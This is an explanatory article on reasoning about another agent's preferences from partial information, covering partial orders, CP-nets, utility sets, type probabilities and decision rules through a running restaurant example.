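# Reasoning about another agent's preferences from partial information

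## Preferences, beliefs and what it means to know them in part

Reasoning about another agent's preferences from partial information means predicting, answering or relying on someone without knowing everything they want. A seller does this with a new customer, and a negotiator does it with the other party. Several fields study parts of the problem. Decision theorists ask how preferences lead to choices. Game theorists add other people who are choosing at the same time and guessing about each other. Preference logicians work out what follows from a few statements like "she prefers this to that", and researchers in belief revision study how an agent should revise its beliefs when new information contradicts them. The *observer* is the agent doing the reasoning, and the *other agent* is the one whose preferences the observer knows only in part.

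### Two facts and six rankings

Ana is the observer and Ben is the other agent. Ben will choose one of four options, a, b, c and d, which could be dishes on a menu. Ana knows that he prefers a to b and c to d, but she does not know how he compares a or b with c or d.

An *outcome* is what an agent ends up with, and an *action* is what the agent does to bring an outcome about. Preferences are primarily about outcomes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm or build a shelter, so she is really ranking the results she can get with them. In Ben's case, we assume for now that ordering a dish brings that dish.

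A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from better to worse, possibly with ties. Logicians usually build it from one relation, "at least as good as". If Ben finds a at least as good as b but not the reverse, he strictly prefers a. If the relation holds in both directions, he is indifferent between the two dishes, and they tie. A full ranking must be complete, meaning that the relation holds in at least one direction between any two outcomes. It must also be transitive, meaning that if a is at least as good as b, and b is at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c. A *partial order* is transitive but need not be complete, so it can leave some pairs uncompared. Ana's two facts make a partial order in which a is above b and c is above d, but neither a nor b is compared with c or d.

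A *completion* is a full ranking that agrees with everything the observer knows. Leaving ties aside, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to rank four dishes. Exactly half of them put a above b, since swapping a and b turns any ranking that does into one that doesn't. Half of those twelve put c above d, by the same argument. That leaves six, written here with the best dish first:

- abcd, acbd, acdb
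- cabd, cadb, cdab

Dish a comes first in three of the six completions and c in the other three. Neither b nor d ever comes first, so Ana can rule them out if Ben picks the dish he likes best. Dishes a and c are his *possible choices*, the options that are best in at least one completion. No dish is a *necessary choice*, which would have to be best in all of them. Allowing ties doesn't change this. There are then 75 rankings of four dishes, 13 of them fit Ana's facts, and all 13 have a, c or both on top.

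Some further facts would narrow the possibilities much more than others. If Ana learned that Ben prefers b to c, transitivity would leave abcd as the only completion. If she learned instead that he prefers c to b, she could rule out only abcd, which would leave five completions.

All of this assumes that Ben's preferences are transitive, which philosophers have disputed. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. Starting with A, she pays to trade it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with her original stamp and 30 cents less. The argument assumes that there is always some sum she would pay for the next swap, whatever she has paid already, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes that way of combining stamps and money as far from uncontroversial. A case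 against transitivity involves a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker might call each neighbouring pair equally good and still clearly prefer the first cup to the last. That example violates the transitivity of indifference but not of strict preference. For four dishes that Ben can easily tell apart, transitivity seems a mild assumption. It is also necessary, because if Ben's strict preferences formed a cycle, there would be no completion for Ana to find.

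A *utility function* represents a ranking by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If only the order matters, any numbers in the right order will do, so 4, 3, 2, 1 and 100, 7, 6, 0 describe the same ranking. To make the gaps between the numbers meaningful, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (building on an idea of Frank Ramsey's) used preferences between lotteries. With a set at 10 and d at 0, if Ben is indifferent between getting c for certain and an 80 percent chance of a with d otherwise, then c is worth 8 to him. If he is indifferent when the chance of a is 40 percent, c is worth 4.

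### A ranking Ana doesn't know, or no ranking at all

Nobody has written down how Ben compares a and c, and this could be for two different reasons. He may have a full ranking that Ana doesn't know, or he may not rank a against c at all, in which case his preferences are *incomplete* and Ana has nothing to discover. What follows is mainly about unknown rankings, but the two cases are easy to confuse, partly because the same mathematics describes both.

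The classic treatment of incomplete preferences is *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, by the game theorist Robert Aumann (1962). It develops a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory that does not assume an agent can compare any two alternatives. Aumann doubted that rationality requires this ability. Someone might prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 percent chance of coffee and a 25 percent chance of tea, but prefer the lottery if those chances were swapped. It does not seem irrational for them to decline to name the exact odds at which their preference flips.

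In this setting, a utility function still gives x a higher number than y whenever Ben prefers x to y, but a higher number for x no longer implies that he prefers it. Suppose Ben has only the two preferences that Ana knows about, a over b and c over d. The numbers 4, 3, 2, 1 for a, b, c, d respect both of them, and so do 2, 1, 4, 3. The first assignment puts a above c and the second puts c above a, so neither assignment alone shows what Ben prefers. His preferences can be recovered from the whole collection of assignments that fit. All of them put a above b, so Ben prefers a to b. Some put a above c and others put c above a, so he has no preference between those two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Aumann with showing that the whole collection of utility functions gives back the preference relation under fairly wide conditions.

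Aumann (1964) corrected two theorems from *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* in a short note with the same title. Theorem B is false as originally stated, but it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preference order, or if a stronger condition replaces the original Archimedean assumption (roughly, that nothing is infinitely better than anything else). Theorem C needed a corresponding correction.

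The same six rankings can represent either Ana's ignorance of Ben's preferences or Ben's own lack of a preference. The difference shows in his choices. Suppose Ben takes a on Monday when c is also on the menu. If he has a full ranking without ties, Ana can cross out the three rankings that put c above a, and she should expect him to pass over c again on Tuesday. If he has no ranking between a and c, she can infer from Monday's choice only that he doesn't prefer c to a. He could take c on Tuesday without having changed his mind, so Ana would be wrong to cross out those three rankings.

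A missing comparison is also different from a tie. Suppose the menu has only b and c, and Ben would be happy with either. Then the kitchen adds a, which he prefers to b. If b and c were tied, he would have to prefer a to c as well, and would now want only a. If he has no ranking between b and c, a rules out b but leaves c as acceptable as before. A small bonus, such as a free coffee with b, should settle a tie in favour of b, but it may not help someone who can't compare b with c to decide.

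Some cases fall between a ranking that Ana doesn't know and a ranking that doesn't exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies incomplete preferences by whether the gaps in them can be resolved. Sometimes there is exactly one way to fill the gap, and observation or reflection would find it. This covers Ana's position, and also a Ben who has never thought about a and c but would reach a definite answer if he did. Sometimes several answers are open and nothing yet determines which one he would settle on. And sometimes the gap can't be filled because the considerations can't be compared. For example, a person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. An observer usually can't tell which of these cases she is facing. Treating the ranking as merely unknown is therefore a working assumption, and it is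 safer for choices about lunch than for comparisons like the pyramids and the panda.

An agent's preferences can also be incomplete because it is unsure of the facts. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) distinguishes indecisiveness in beliefs from indecisiveness in tastes. In the model of indecisive beliefs, the agent has one utility function and several probability estimates that it can't choose between; in the model of indecisive tastes, it has one probability estimate and several utility functions. Suppose Ben can't decide whether to eat on the terrace. He may have no idea how likely rain is, or he may know the odds but be unable to weigh fresh air against a wet shirt. A forecast would help only in the first case.

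### From what Ben wants to what Ben does

Even with a complete and correct ranking of Ben's preferences, Ana could not tell what he will do. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) defends the more common view among philosophers, that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Someone who prefers vegetarian food orders the falafel because she believes it is vegetarian. If she stopped believing that, she would order something else, though her preferences would be the same. Ignoring beliefs can also lead an observer to infer the wrong preferences. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she mistakes it for avocado cream, an onlooker who concludes that she likes wasabi by the spoonful will predict her later choices poorly. Revealed preference theory, which grew out of Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal to rebuild the theory of demand on observed choices, comes close to denying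 this role for beliefs. Its strongest version holds that preferences just are patterns in choice.

Standard economic models of consumer choice assume that buyers know everything relevant about what is on offer. If they did, they would have no false beliefs about it. Some economists also argue that it is useful to leave the causes of choice unexamined. That may be fine for describing market demand, but it doesn't help Ana much, because she wants to know what Ben will do in a situation she hasn't seen him in, and he may be misinformed about that situation.

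Ana's two facts are about dishes, but Ben chooses what to order, and his order may not bring the dish he names. If he believes that the waiter always confuses a and b, he may order b to get a. Ana's confident exclusion of b then fails, although both of her facts are true. If Ben is uncertain what an order will bring, the order of his preferences isn't enough to predict his choice, even when his beliefs are known. Suppose his ranking is acbd, and he thinks that ordering a gives him an even chance of getting a or d, while ordering c is sure to bring c. If a is worth 10 to him and d is worth 0, ordering a has an expected utility of 5. With the same ranking and beliefs, he should order c if c is worth 8 to him and a if c is worth 4.

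The available options matter as well. Ben can't have a dish that has sold out, and the menu can also change what an option means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Erna, a dinner guest who politely takes nothing when the fruit basket holds one last apple. She would have taken the apple if there had been an orange as well. If the outcomes are just "apple" and "nothing", no single ranking explains both choices. A single ranking can explain them if one of the outcomes is "taking the last piece of fruit", but an observer has to know enough about manners to describe it that way.

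Finally, people sometimes fail to choose what they like best. If Ben orders his favourite dish nine times in ten, he otherwise picks at random among the other three. Whether his favourite is a or c, those three include b and d, the dishes that Ana ruled out, so the chance that he orders one of them is 1/10 × 2/3, or one in fifteen. Ana can ignore that chance when she is guessing his lunch, but it may be far too large if she is deciding whether to trust him to make a choice for her.

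### Beliefs and how they change

Ben's action depends on what he believes, so Ana needs a way to describe his beliefs and how they change when he learns something. A *plausibility ordering* ranks possible states of the world by how readily an agent would believe them, and the agent believes whatever is true in all of the most plausible states. *Belief revision* means changing those beliefs to fit new information about a world that has not changed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the dominant theory goes back to a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who wanted an agent to accept the new information and give up no more of its old beliefs than it has to. In a later formulation by Adam Grove, the agent considers only the states in which the new information is true and bases its new beliefs on the most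 plausible of them. Booth and Varzinczak (2026), in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, call this plausibility ranking a "preference order", as is common in the field, but it is unrelated to what the agent would like to be true.

Suppose Ben's ranking is acbd. He arrives thinking it most plausible that the kitchen is open and has every dish, somewhat less plausible that it is open but has run out of a, and least plausible that it closed early. Someone tells him that he can't get a. This is true in the last two states, and he moves to the more plausible one, so he still believes that the kitchen is open, and he orders c. If Ana sees only the order, she may write down that he prefers c to a, when only his belief about the kitchen changed.

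## Recording what is known and predicting a choice from it

Ana can record what she knows about Ben as a partial order, a CP-net, a set of utility functions or a probability distribution over types. Each form can hold only some kinds of information and has its own rule for predicting a choice. Except where we discuss beliefs, we assume that Ben knows what is on the menu, gets what he orders and orders what he likes best.

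### Partial orders

Ana can predict Ben's choice from her partial order, a over b and c over d, without listing its six completions. She crosses out every dish that she knows Ben likes less than another dish on the menu. The remaining dishes are his possible choices, and if only one remains, it is his necessary choice. Here she crosses out b because he prefers a, and d because he prefers c, which leaves a and c as his possible choices.

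Ertemel (2026) proves this rule with a standard argument in *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation*. If Ana knows that Ben prefers some dish on the menu to x, then every completion puts that dish above x, so x is never best. If she knows of no such dish, she can add "x over y" for every other dish y without creating a cycle. A cycle would require her existing facts to rank some y above x, directly or through a chain of comparisons, and then y would be a dish she knows he prefers to x. So at least one completion has x on top.

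Now suppose Ana learns that Ben prefers a to c. By transitivity he also prefers a to d, so a beats everything else on the menu and becomes his necessary choice. Three completions remain (abcd, acbd and acdb). Ana still can't say how b compares with c or d, but she can predict Ben's choice because a comes first in all three. Ertemel also shows that further comparisons consistent with the earlier ones can never add to the possible choices from a given menu. Ana can therefore stop asking about this menu once only one dish is left as a possible choice.

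The rule takes little work to apply. With 20 dishes there are about 2.4 billion billion full rankings, but Ana has to check at most 380 ordered pairs. She should work out every comparison that follows by transitivity before she removes anything from the menu. If she knows that Ben prefers a to b and b to c, and the kitchen runs out of b, she still needs to remember that he prefers a to c. She can then handle the smaller menu by keeping only the comparisons between the remaining items, as *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) sets out. If she starts from her original two facts and a is unavailable, only the preference for c over d remains, so Ben's possible choices are b and c.

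Partial orders can also arise without people stating their preferences. Ertemel mainly studies someone who chooses once in the ordinary way and again after a prompt that draws attention to one kind of consequence, such as long-run welfare or the effect on other people. In the model, the prompt can reverse a comparison only in favour of the option that is better on the emphasised dimension. Suppose Ben's everyday ranking is acbd, and the dishes from most to least healthy are c, a, b and d. A leaflet about healthy eating could lead him to swap a and c. It could not reverse any other pair, because in each of those he already prefers the healthier dish. The comparisons that can't be reversed form a partial order, and its possible choices are again a and c. This assumes that the leaflet tells Ben nothing new. If it corrects a false belief about what is in the dishes, the prediction no longer follows.

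The terms "possible choice" and "necessary choice" adapt "possible winner" and "necessary winner", which Konczak and Lang (2005) defined for elections in *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences*. A possible winner wins under at least one way of completing all the voters' rankings, and a necessary winner wins under every way. Suppose six of ten voters put the same candidate first, and the other four have not said where they would rank a late entrant. Under plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first places wins, the six voters' favourite is a necessary winner because the other four rankings cannot change the result. Ana's problem is equivalent to an election with one voter.

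Elections are much harder to compute, and even Ana's case shows why. Konczak and Lang proposed a shortcut that compares a candidate's best possible score with each rival's worst possible score. Dish b can come second at best, so under plurality it scores 0. Dishes a and c can each come as low as third, and d can come last, so each of them can score 0 too. The shortcut therefore counts b as a possible winner, although b comes first in none of the six completions. It fails because it takes each rival's worst case separately, but the rivals can't all score 0 in the same ranking, since one of them has to come first and score 1.

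Later researchers found that identifying possible winners is often hard, according to Lang's survey *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge* (2020). The problem gets no easier if each voter fully ranks some of the candidates and says nothing about the rest, according to *Finding Possible Winners in Spatial Voting with Incomplete Information* (2025). If each voter instead sorts the candidates into ranked groups, a fast method exists for rules that award only two different scores, such as plurality, but the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves every case quickly) for rules with three or four. These difficulties don't affect an observer who is predicting one person's choice. A partial order is the natural record for her when the options are few enough to list and she mainly wants to know what she can rule out.

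### CP-nets

Listing the options becomes impractical when each one combines several features. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 outcomes, and nobody will compare them all. In a 2004 paper, Craig Boutilier and colleagues described a more compact record, the CP-net, which relies on the way people usually state preferences. *Preference-Based Goal Refinement in BDI Agents* (Mohajeriparizi, Sileno and van Engers, 2022) gives the example of someone who says she prefers a French restaurant to an Italian one. She means that she prefers French food if everything else is equal, not that she would eat it at any price. She may also have conditional preferences, such as fish over meat if the restaurant is French.

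A CP-net has a graph and a set of tables. An arrow from one feature to another means that the preference about the second depends on the value of the first, called its parent. Each feature has a table with one row for every combination of its parents' values. If none of the ten features has more than two parents, no table needs more than four rows, so at most 40 rows cover all 1,024 outcomes.

Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Change*, use the example of a traveller flying from Paris to Hong Kong. She prefers to travel by day rather than overnight. By day she prefers a flight with a stop, and overnight she prefers a nonstop flight. The graph has one arrow, from the period of travel to the number of stops, and the tables have three rows between them:

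| Feature | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Period | none | day over night |
| Stops | by day | stop over nonstop |
| Stops | by night | nonstop over stop |

To find her favourite, an observer uses a procedure called the *forward sweep*. It starts with the features that have no parents and gives each its preferred value, which here sets the period to day. It then follows the arrows down to the other features and gives each the value ranked first in the table row that matches the values already chosen. The row for day ranks a stop first, so the prediction is a day flight with a stop. The sweep visits each feature once and works whenever the arrows don't form a loop. In *Grounding Strategic Conversation*, Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2013) use CP-nets to predict trades in a board game and point out that the sweep runs in linear time.

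The three rows also show how she ranks the other flights. She prefers a stop to nonstop by day, day to night when both flights are nonstop, and nonstop to a stop by night. Her ranking, from most to least preferred, is therefore day with a stop, day nonstop, night nonstop, and night with a stop. If the airline has no day flights with a stop, the observer should expect her to take the day nonstop.

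Most CP-nets leave some pairs of options unranked. Suppose another traveller prefers day to night, an aisle seat to a window seat, and a hot meal to none, and none of these preferences depends on the others. One flight is overnight with an aisle seat and a meal. The other is by day with a window seat and no meal. The all-else-equal reading doesn't rank these flights, because each is better than the other in some way, so the traveller could choose either. *Preference Change* ranks such pairs with two further principles: violating more preferences is worse than violating fewer, and, when the numbers are equal, it is worse to violate a preference on which others depend. The overnight flight violates one preference and the day flight violates two, so the first principle favours the overnight flight. But someone who can't sleep on planes would take the day flight. An observer who counts violations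 should know that she is assuming all the preferences matter about equally.

Comparing two given outcomes can also take much more work than finding the best one. To show that one flight is better than another, an observer looks for a chain of changes from the worse flight to the better one, each improving a single feature. With many features, there may be very many chains to search. Mohajeriparizi and colleagues instead ask a weaker question, whether the CP-net allows one outcome to be better than the other. They consider this sufficient in many applications.

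The traveller's beliefs also matter, as an example from Cadilhac and colleagues shows. A smoker prefers smoking to not smoking, and a peaceful life to being nagged by her friends. The forward sweep picks smoking in peace, but she believes her friends will nag her if she smokes, so the observer has to rule that outcome out. The best remaining outcomes are smoking with nagging and not smoking in peace, and each violates one preference. From this CP-net and her beliefs, the observer can't tell whether she will smoke.

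#### Filling in missing rows

An observer usually knows only some of the rows. Cadilhac and colleagues treat these as a partial description that fits every complete CP-net containing them. To predict a choice, they fill in the missing rows by assuming the agent is indifferent, then run the usual procedure. This always produces an answer, but it doesn't distinguish preferences the observer doesn't know from real indifference.

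Suppose a travel agent knows that a traveller prefers day flights to night flights and, by day, a stop to nonstop, but has never asked about stops at night. The day flights sell out. The agent has by default recorded the traveller as indifferent between night flights, so sees no reason to ask and books one with a stop. The traveller actually prefers nonstop at night, so this is the worst of the four options, and one question would have prevented it.

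The default can even produce a contradiction. Suppose the agent knows both rows about stops but not whether the traveller prefers day or night. From the rows, she prefers a day flight with a stop to a day nonstop, and a night nonstop to a night flight with a stop. By default, day and night are tied when other things are equal, so the two nonstops tie and the two flights with a stop tie. Together, these comparisons put the day flight with a stop above itself, so no ranking fits. The forward sweep doesn't reveal the contradiction, because it picks either period and returns a day flight with a stop or a night nonstop. Counting violations gives a consistent ranking, with those two flights tied at the top. But it puts a day flight with a stop above a night flight with a stop, so she is no longer indifferent between day and night when other things are equal.

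It seems safer to leave the missing rows open and ask which outcomes are possible choices. This is easy to check if every flight is available. A flight is then a possible choice if no known row favours a different value for any of its features, given the values of that feature's parents. In the last example, the possible choices are a day flight with a stop and a night nonstop. The sweep could return either one, but now the agent can see that the choice between day and night is still open. A CP-net works well when options have many features, the preference for each feature depends on only a few others, and people can state the rows directly.

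### Sets of utility functions

Neither a partial order over dishes nor a CP-net has room for the fact that Ben would accept an even chance of a or d instead of getting c for certain. A *set of utility functions* does. Ana writes each thing she knows as a linear constraint on the numbers u(a), u(b), u(c) and u(d), and keeps every assignment of numbers that satisfies all of them:

- u(a) ≥ u(b) + 1
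- u(c) ≥ u(d) + 1
- ½u(a) + ½u(d) ≥ u(c)

The 1 in the first two lines keeps the preferences strict. It doesn't rule out any pattern of preferences, because utility has no natural unit and Ana can always scale up the utilities until every known gap is at least 1.

One dish *dominates* another if it has the higher utility in every assignment that remains. Ana can check this by *linear programming*, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. To compare a with c, she finds the smallest possible value of u(a) − u(c). It is 1, which is above zero, so a dominates c. This is because Ben likes d less than c, so an even chance of a or d could only be worth as much as c if he likes a more than c. Dish a is now his necessary choice, although nobody told Ana how he compares a with c.

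A dish that no other dish beats is always a possible choice under a plain partial order, but not always under a set of utility functions. Suppose Ben scores dishes for taste and lightness and adds the two scores with weights w and 1 − w, which Ana doesn't know. The first dish scores 10 for taste and 0 for lightness, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 and 4. The third dish is worth 4 whatever w is. It beats the first when w is below 0.4 and the second when w is above 0.6, so neither dominates it, and Ana would keep it as a possible choice if she compared only pairs. But the better of the first two is always worth at least 5, so Ben never orders the third. To detect this, Ana needs another linear program, which finds the largest margin by which the third dish could beat both of the others at once. That margin is −1, so the third dish is not a possible choice.

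Cadilhac and colleagues turn a CP-net into utilities when they need to combine it with beliefs. They require only that a better outcome gets a utility at least as high as a worse one. A function that gives every outcome the same number would meet this requirement, so an observer who wants predictions has to require that better outcomes get strictly higher utilities. Many functions would still qualify, and they can lead to different predictions. In one of their examples, a shopper who would rather drive than take the bus sees that all the car parks are full. Suppose she now has a 20 percent chance of getting to the shops by car and a 90 percent chance by bus, and that failing to get there is worth 0. If shopping by car is worth 2 and shopping by bus is worth 1, the bus is better, by 0.9 to 0.4. If shopping by car is worth 10 instead, she should still drive. Under both assignments, she prefers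 the car, other things being equal. To predict her choice, the observer needs to know whether going by car is worth more than 4.5 times as much to her as going by bus.

Computing the prediction is rarely a problem, since standard software solves large linear programs quickly. Ana solves one for each pair of options she wants to compare and one for each possible choice she wants to confirm. Getting the constraints is harder, because people find it easier to say that they prefer fish to soup than to name the odds at which they would gamble on getting fish. Recording preferences in this form is worth the trouble when the choice involves risk, money or trade-offs between measurable features.

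### Probabilities over types

If a and c are both possible choices, Ana may want to know which is more likely. She gives a probability to each *type*, which is one full description of what Ben wants and knows. A choice rule gives the probability that each type orders each dish. To find the probability that Ben orders a particular dish, Ana multiplies each type's probability by the probability that this type orders it, then adds up the results.

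In the simplest case, each type always acts in the same way. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) uses probability distributions of this kind to represent what one agent thinks about another. In its example, Alice can give Bob money to invest, and Bob can either share the proceeds or keep them. If Alice thinks there is a 70 percent chance that Bob is the type who always shares, she also predicts a 70 percent chance that he will share.

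A noisy choice rule allows that people don't always pick what they like best. *Estimation, Prediction, and Assortment Optimization for Markov Chain Choice Models* (Akcay, Berbeglia and Lin, 2026) describes the multinomial logit as by far the most popular choice model in practice. In this model, each option has a positive weight that grows exponentially with its average utility, and the chance of choosing an option is its weight divided by the total weight of the options on the menu. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 3/4 chance that Ben's ranking is acbd and a 1/4 chance that it is cadb. Under either ranking, the weights from best to worst are 8, 4, 2 and 1.

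| Dish | If acbd | If cadb | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8/15 | 4/15 | 47% |
| c | 4/15 | 8/15 | 33% |
| b | 2/15 | 1/15 | 12% |
| d | 1/15 | 2/15 | 8% |

Ben now has a one in five chance of choosing dish b or d, although he likes them least under both types. If each step down the ranking divided the weight by ten instead of two, that chance would be about one percent. The noise level can matter as much as the ranking, and Ana can't work out the noise level from her two facts.

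Ana also has to decide where the noise comes from. If Ben makes a fresh random choice every day, he may order b tomorrow even if he took a over b today. Akcay and colleagues assume instead that each customer has a fixed ranking, drawn at random. Under this assumption, a customer who once bought a when b was available will never buy b while a is on offer. The two assumptions can give the same forecast for a new customer but very different forecasts for a regular one.

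A partial order and probabilities work well together when rankings are fixed. The observer starts with a probability for every full ranking, discards the rankings that contradict the partial order, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. In an example from Akcay and colleagues, four rankings fit a customer's past purchases, with initial probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Two of them, with a combined probability of 0.4, put product 4 above buying nothing. The four probabilities sum to 0.6, so if only product 4 is on offer, the customer has a 0.4/0.6, or two-in-three, chance of buying it.

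Akcay and colleagues prove that calculating the probability of a customer's purchase history is #P-hard in general, even when the model's parameters are known. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP-hard puzzle. The amount of computation grows with the number of ways to order the products the customer has bought, so it stays manageable for short histories. A fast approximation for the logit model divides each product's weight by the total weight of that product and everything known to rank below it, then multiplies the results. It is exact when the known comparisons form separate branching trees, as Ana's do. With equal weights it gives ½ × ½, or a quarter, which matches her 6 completions out of 24. On simulated data and a set of sushi rankings, methods that used each customer's partial order predicted choices better than a standard method that treated every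 purchase as if it came from a different person.

#### "All completions equally likely"

Suppose Ana has no idea how likely the six completions are, so she gives each a probability of 1/6. Only one of them, abcd, puts b above c. Her seemingly neutral probabilities therefore imply odds of five to one that Ben prefers c to b, although she knows nothing direct about that pair.

The rationale for the bet is that Ana knows b loses to something and c beats something. If all 24 rankings were equally likely before she learned these two facts, they would be evidence that Ben prefers c to b. But the rankings may not have been equally likely. Suppose a and b are fish, c and d are meat, and Ben either likes all fish better than all meat or the other way round, with equal chances. Her two facts then leave only abcd and cdab, and the chance that he prefers b to c is one half.

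Treating all cases as equally likely also makes the answer depend on how Ana lists the cases. If she allows ties, 13 rankings fit her facts, and only one puts b strictly above c. The chance drops from 1/6 to 1/13, though Ana has learned nothing new about Ben. The forecast can also depend on which questions were asked. With the original two facts, a has a 50 percent chance of beating c. Suppose Ana adds that Ben prefers a to e, a plate of raw onions. Now 20 rankings of the five dishes fit, and 12 of them put a above c, so the chance rises to 60 percent. But almost anyone would prefer a to raw onions, so Ana should learn almost nothing about a and c from this fact.

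Research on elections often uses completions as a rough measure of probability. Lang describes work that defines a candidate's chance of winning as the proportion of completions in which that candidate wins. This proportion is hard to compute exactly, but sampling gives good estimates for some voting rules. Lang also mentions later work with a more realistic family of distributions. The Mallows model, which Akcay and colleagues use to generate some of their test data, is one of the best-known alternatives to equal chances. It starts from a central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the more pairs they reverse. If most diners rank the dishes abcd, and each reversed pair halves a ranking's probability, then among Ana's six completions the chance that Ben prefers b to c is 16/35, or 46 percent, and the chance that a is his favourite is 80 percent. These numbers are only as reliable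 as the central ranking. Ana can check that ranking against what other diners order, but she has no similar reason to believe in equal chances.

Ana should record probabilities over types when she has data on similar people, or when she needs to weigh one possible choice against another. Without such data, she should report that a and c are both possible rather than invent a number.

### Wrong menus, missing options and false independence

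All four records can lead an observer to a wrong prediction even when every preference in them is correct, for example if she is wrong about the menu. Suppose Ana knows that Ben prefers a to c, and confidently predicts a. If the kitchen has run out of a, his possible choices are b and c, and she had ruled out b. If she isn't sure what is available, she can work out the possible choices for every menu she considers likely and combine them. She can be certain that he will choose a dish whenever it is available only if she knows that he prefers it to everything else that might appear. This is easy to check for a single person but can be very hard in elections. *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* (2025) discusses the Necessary President problem, which is to decide whether a party has a candidate who will win no matter whom the other parties nominate. Faliszewski and colleagues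 proved that this problem is coNP-complete for plurality voting, so probably no method solves it quickly in every case.

An option may also be missing from the record. If Ana hears of a new dish e, a partial order handles it reasonably well. She knows of nothing that beats e, so e is a possible choice, and a is no longer a necessary one. In an election, newcomers can change which of the old candidates can win. In an example from Lang's survey, twelve voters give a five first places, b four and c three, and ties go to a, then b, then c, then any newcomer. With one newcomer, c can't win, because a and b would each have to fall to two first places, and the newcomer would then have five. With two newcomers, those five votes can split three and two. Candidate c then ties for first with one of the newcomers and can win on the tie-break.

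A new option can also change how a single person ranks the old ones. In another example from Cadilhac and colleagues, a diner who prefers fish to soup tries a soup with turmeric, which she has never heard of. From then on, she prefers soup whenever turmeric is available. An observer couldn't have put this in the CP-net beforehand, because the net had no variable for turmeric. Probabilities over types have a similar problem. If a type isn't on Ana's list, its probability is effectively zero, and the usual rules for updating probabilities will never raise it, whatever Ben does.

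The third cause is a false assumption of independence. Suppose the travel agent has only booked the traveller on day flights to Hong Kong, and records that she prefers a stop, with no arrow to that preference from the period of travel. When only night flights are left, the agent predicts that she will choose one with a stop, which is her least favourite option. A set of utility functions has the same weakness if each function adds up separate scores for each feature, because it cannot express that a stop is good by day and bad by night.

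The logit rule assumes that if a sells out, its share goes to the other dishes in proportion to their weights, whatever a's fans like. Suppose the weights across all diners are 8 for a, 4 for c, 2 for b and 1 for d. Without a, the forecast is 57 percent for c and 29 percent for b. But if a and b are the only fish dishes, most people who wanted a may switch to b. The Markov chain model that Akcay and colleagues study can represent this. A customer starts at a favourite product and, if it isn't available, moves to another with a probability that depends on the product she is leaving. If three quarters of a's fans move to b and the rest to c, the forecast is 53 percent for b and 40 percent for c, which reverses their order. However, the observer has to estimate far more numbers. Four dishes require twelve probabilities of moving from one dish to another, in addition to the probabilities of starting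 at each dish.

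## Choosing your own action when the other's choice is uncertain

Ana often has to act before she knows what Ben will choose. Suppose she has to buy the wine for dinner before he orders. One bottle goes well with a, another goes well with c, and a rosé is passable with both, so she can prepare for a, prepare for c or hedge. We assume for now that Ben doesn't care about the wine. His possible choices are still a and c, so the table omits b and d. It shows how good each combination of wine and order is for Ana, followed by two figures for each action that we will use shortly.

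| Ana's action | Ben orders a | Ben orders c | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for a | 10 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Prepare for c | 0 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Hedge | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

### Expected value, maximin and minimax regret

To use *expected value*, Ana weights each payoff by its probability. If p is the chance that Ben orders a, preparing for a is worth 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p, preparing for c is worth 8 − 8p, and hedging is worth 4 − p. The first two are equal when p = 0.375, so she should prepare for a if she thinks p is higher than that and for c if she thinks it is lower.

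She doesn't need an exact probability to choose a bottle. Our earlier forecasts of how often a beats c ranged from 50 percent, with all six completions equally likely, to 80 percent, with most diners' rankings close to abcd. She would choose the same bottle under any of these forecasts. If she knew only that the chance was between 20 and 60 percent, she would have to ask Ben or use another rule.

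*Maximin* needs no probabilities. Ana picks the action whose worst payoff is highest. The worst payoffs are 2, 0 and 3, so she hedges.

*Minimax regret* doesn't need probabilities either. An action's regret is how much less it yields than the best action would have in the same case. If Ben orders a, the best Ana could have done is 10, so her regret from hedging is 7. If he orders c, the best is 8, and her regret from hedging is 4. Her largest regret is 7 if she hedges, 10 if she prepares for c and 6 if she prepares for a, so she prepares for a. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (Hyafil and Boutilier, 2012) describes this as the most natural rule for an agent who knows which types are possible but not how likely they are.

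Under minimax regret, an option Ana doesn't pick can still change which one she does. Suppose the shop also sells a bottle worth 13 with c and 0 with a. The best she could do if Ben orders c is now 13 instead of 8. Her largest regrets become 11 for preparing for a, 10 for preparing for c, 9 for hedging and 10 for the new bottle. The new bottle's availability makes her switch from preparing for a to hedging, even though she doesn't buy it. Expected value and maximin don't have this problem, since each scores an action using only that action's own payoffs.

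### Is it ever right to hedge?

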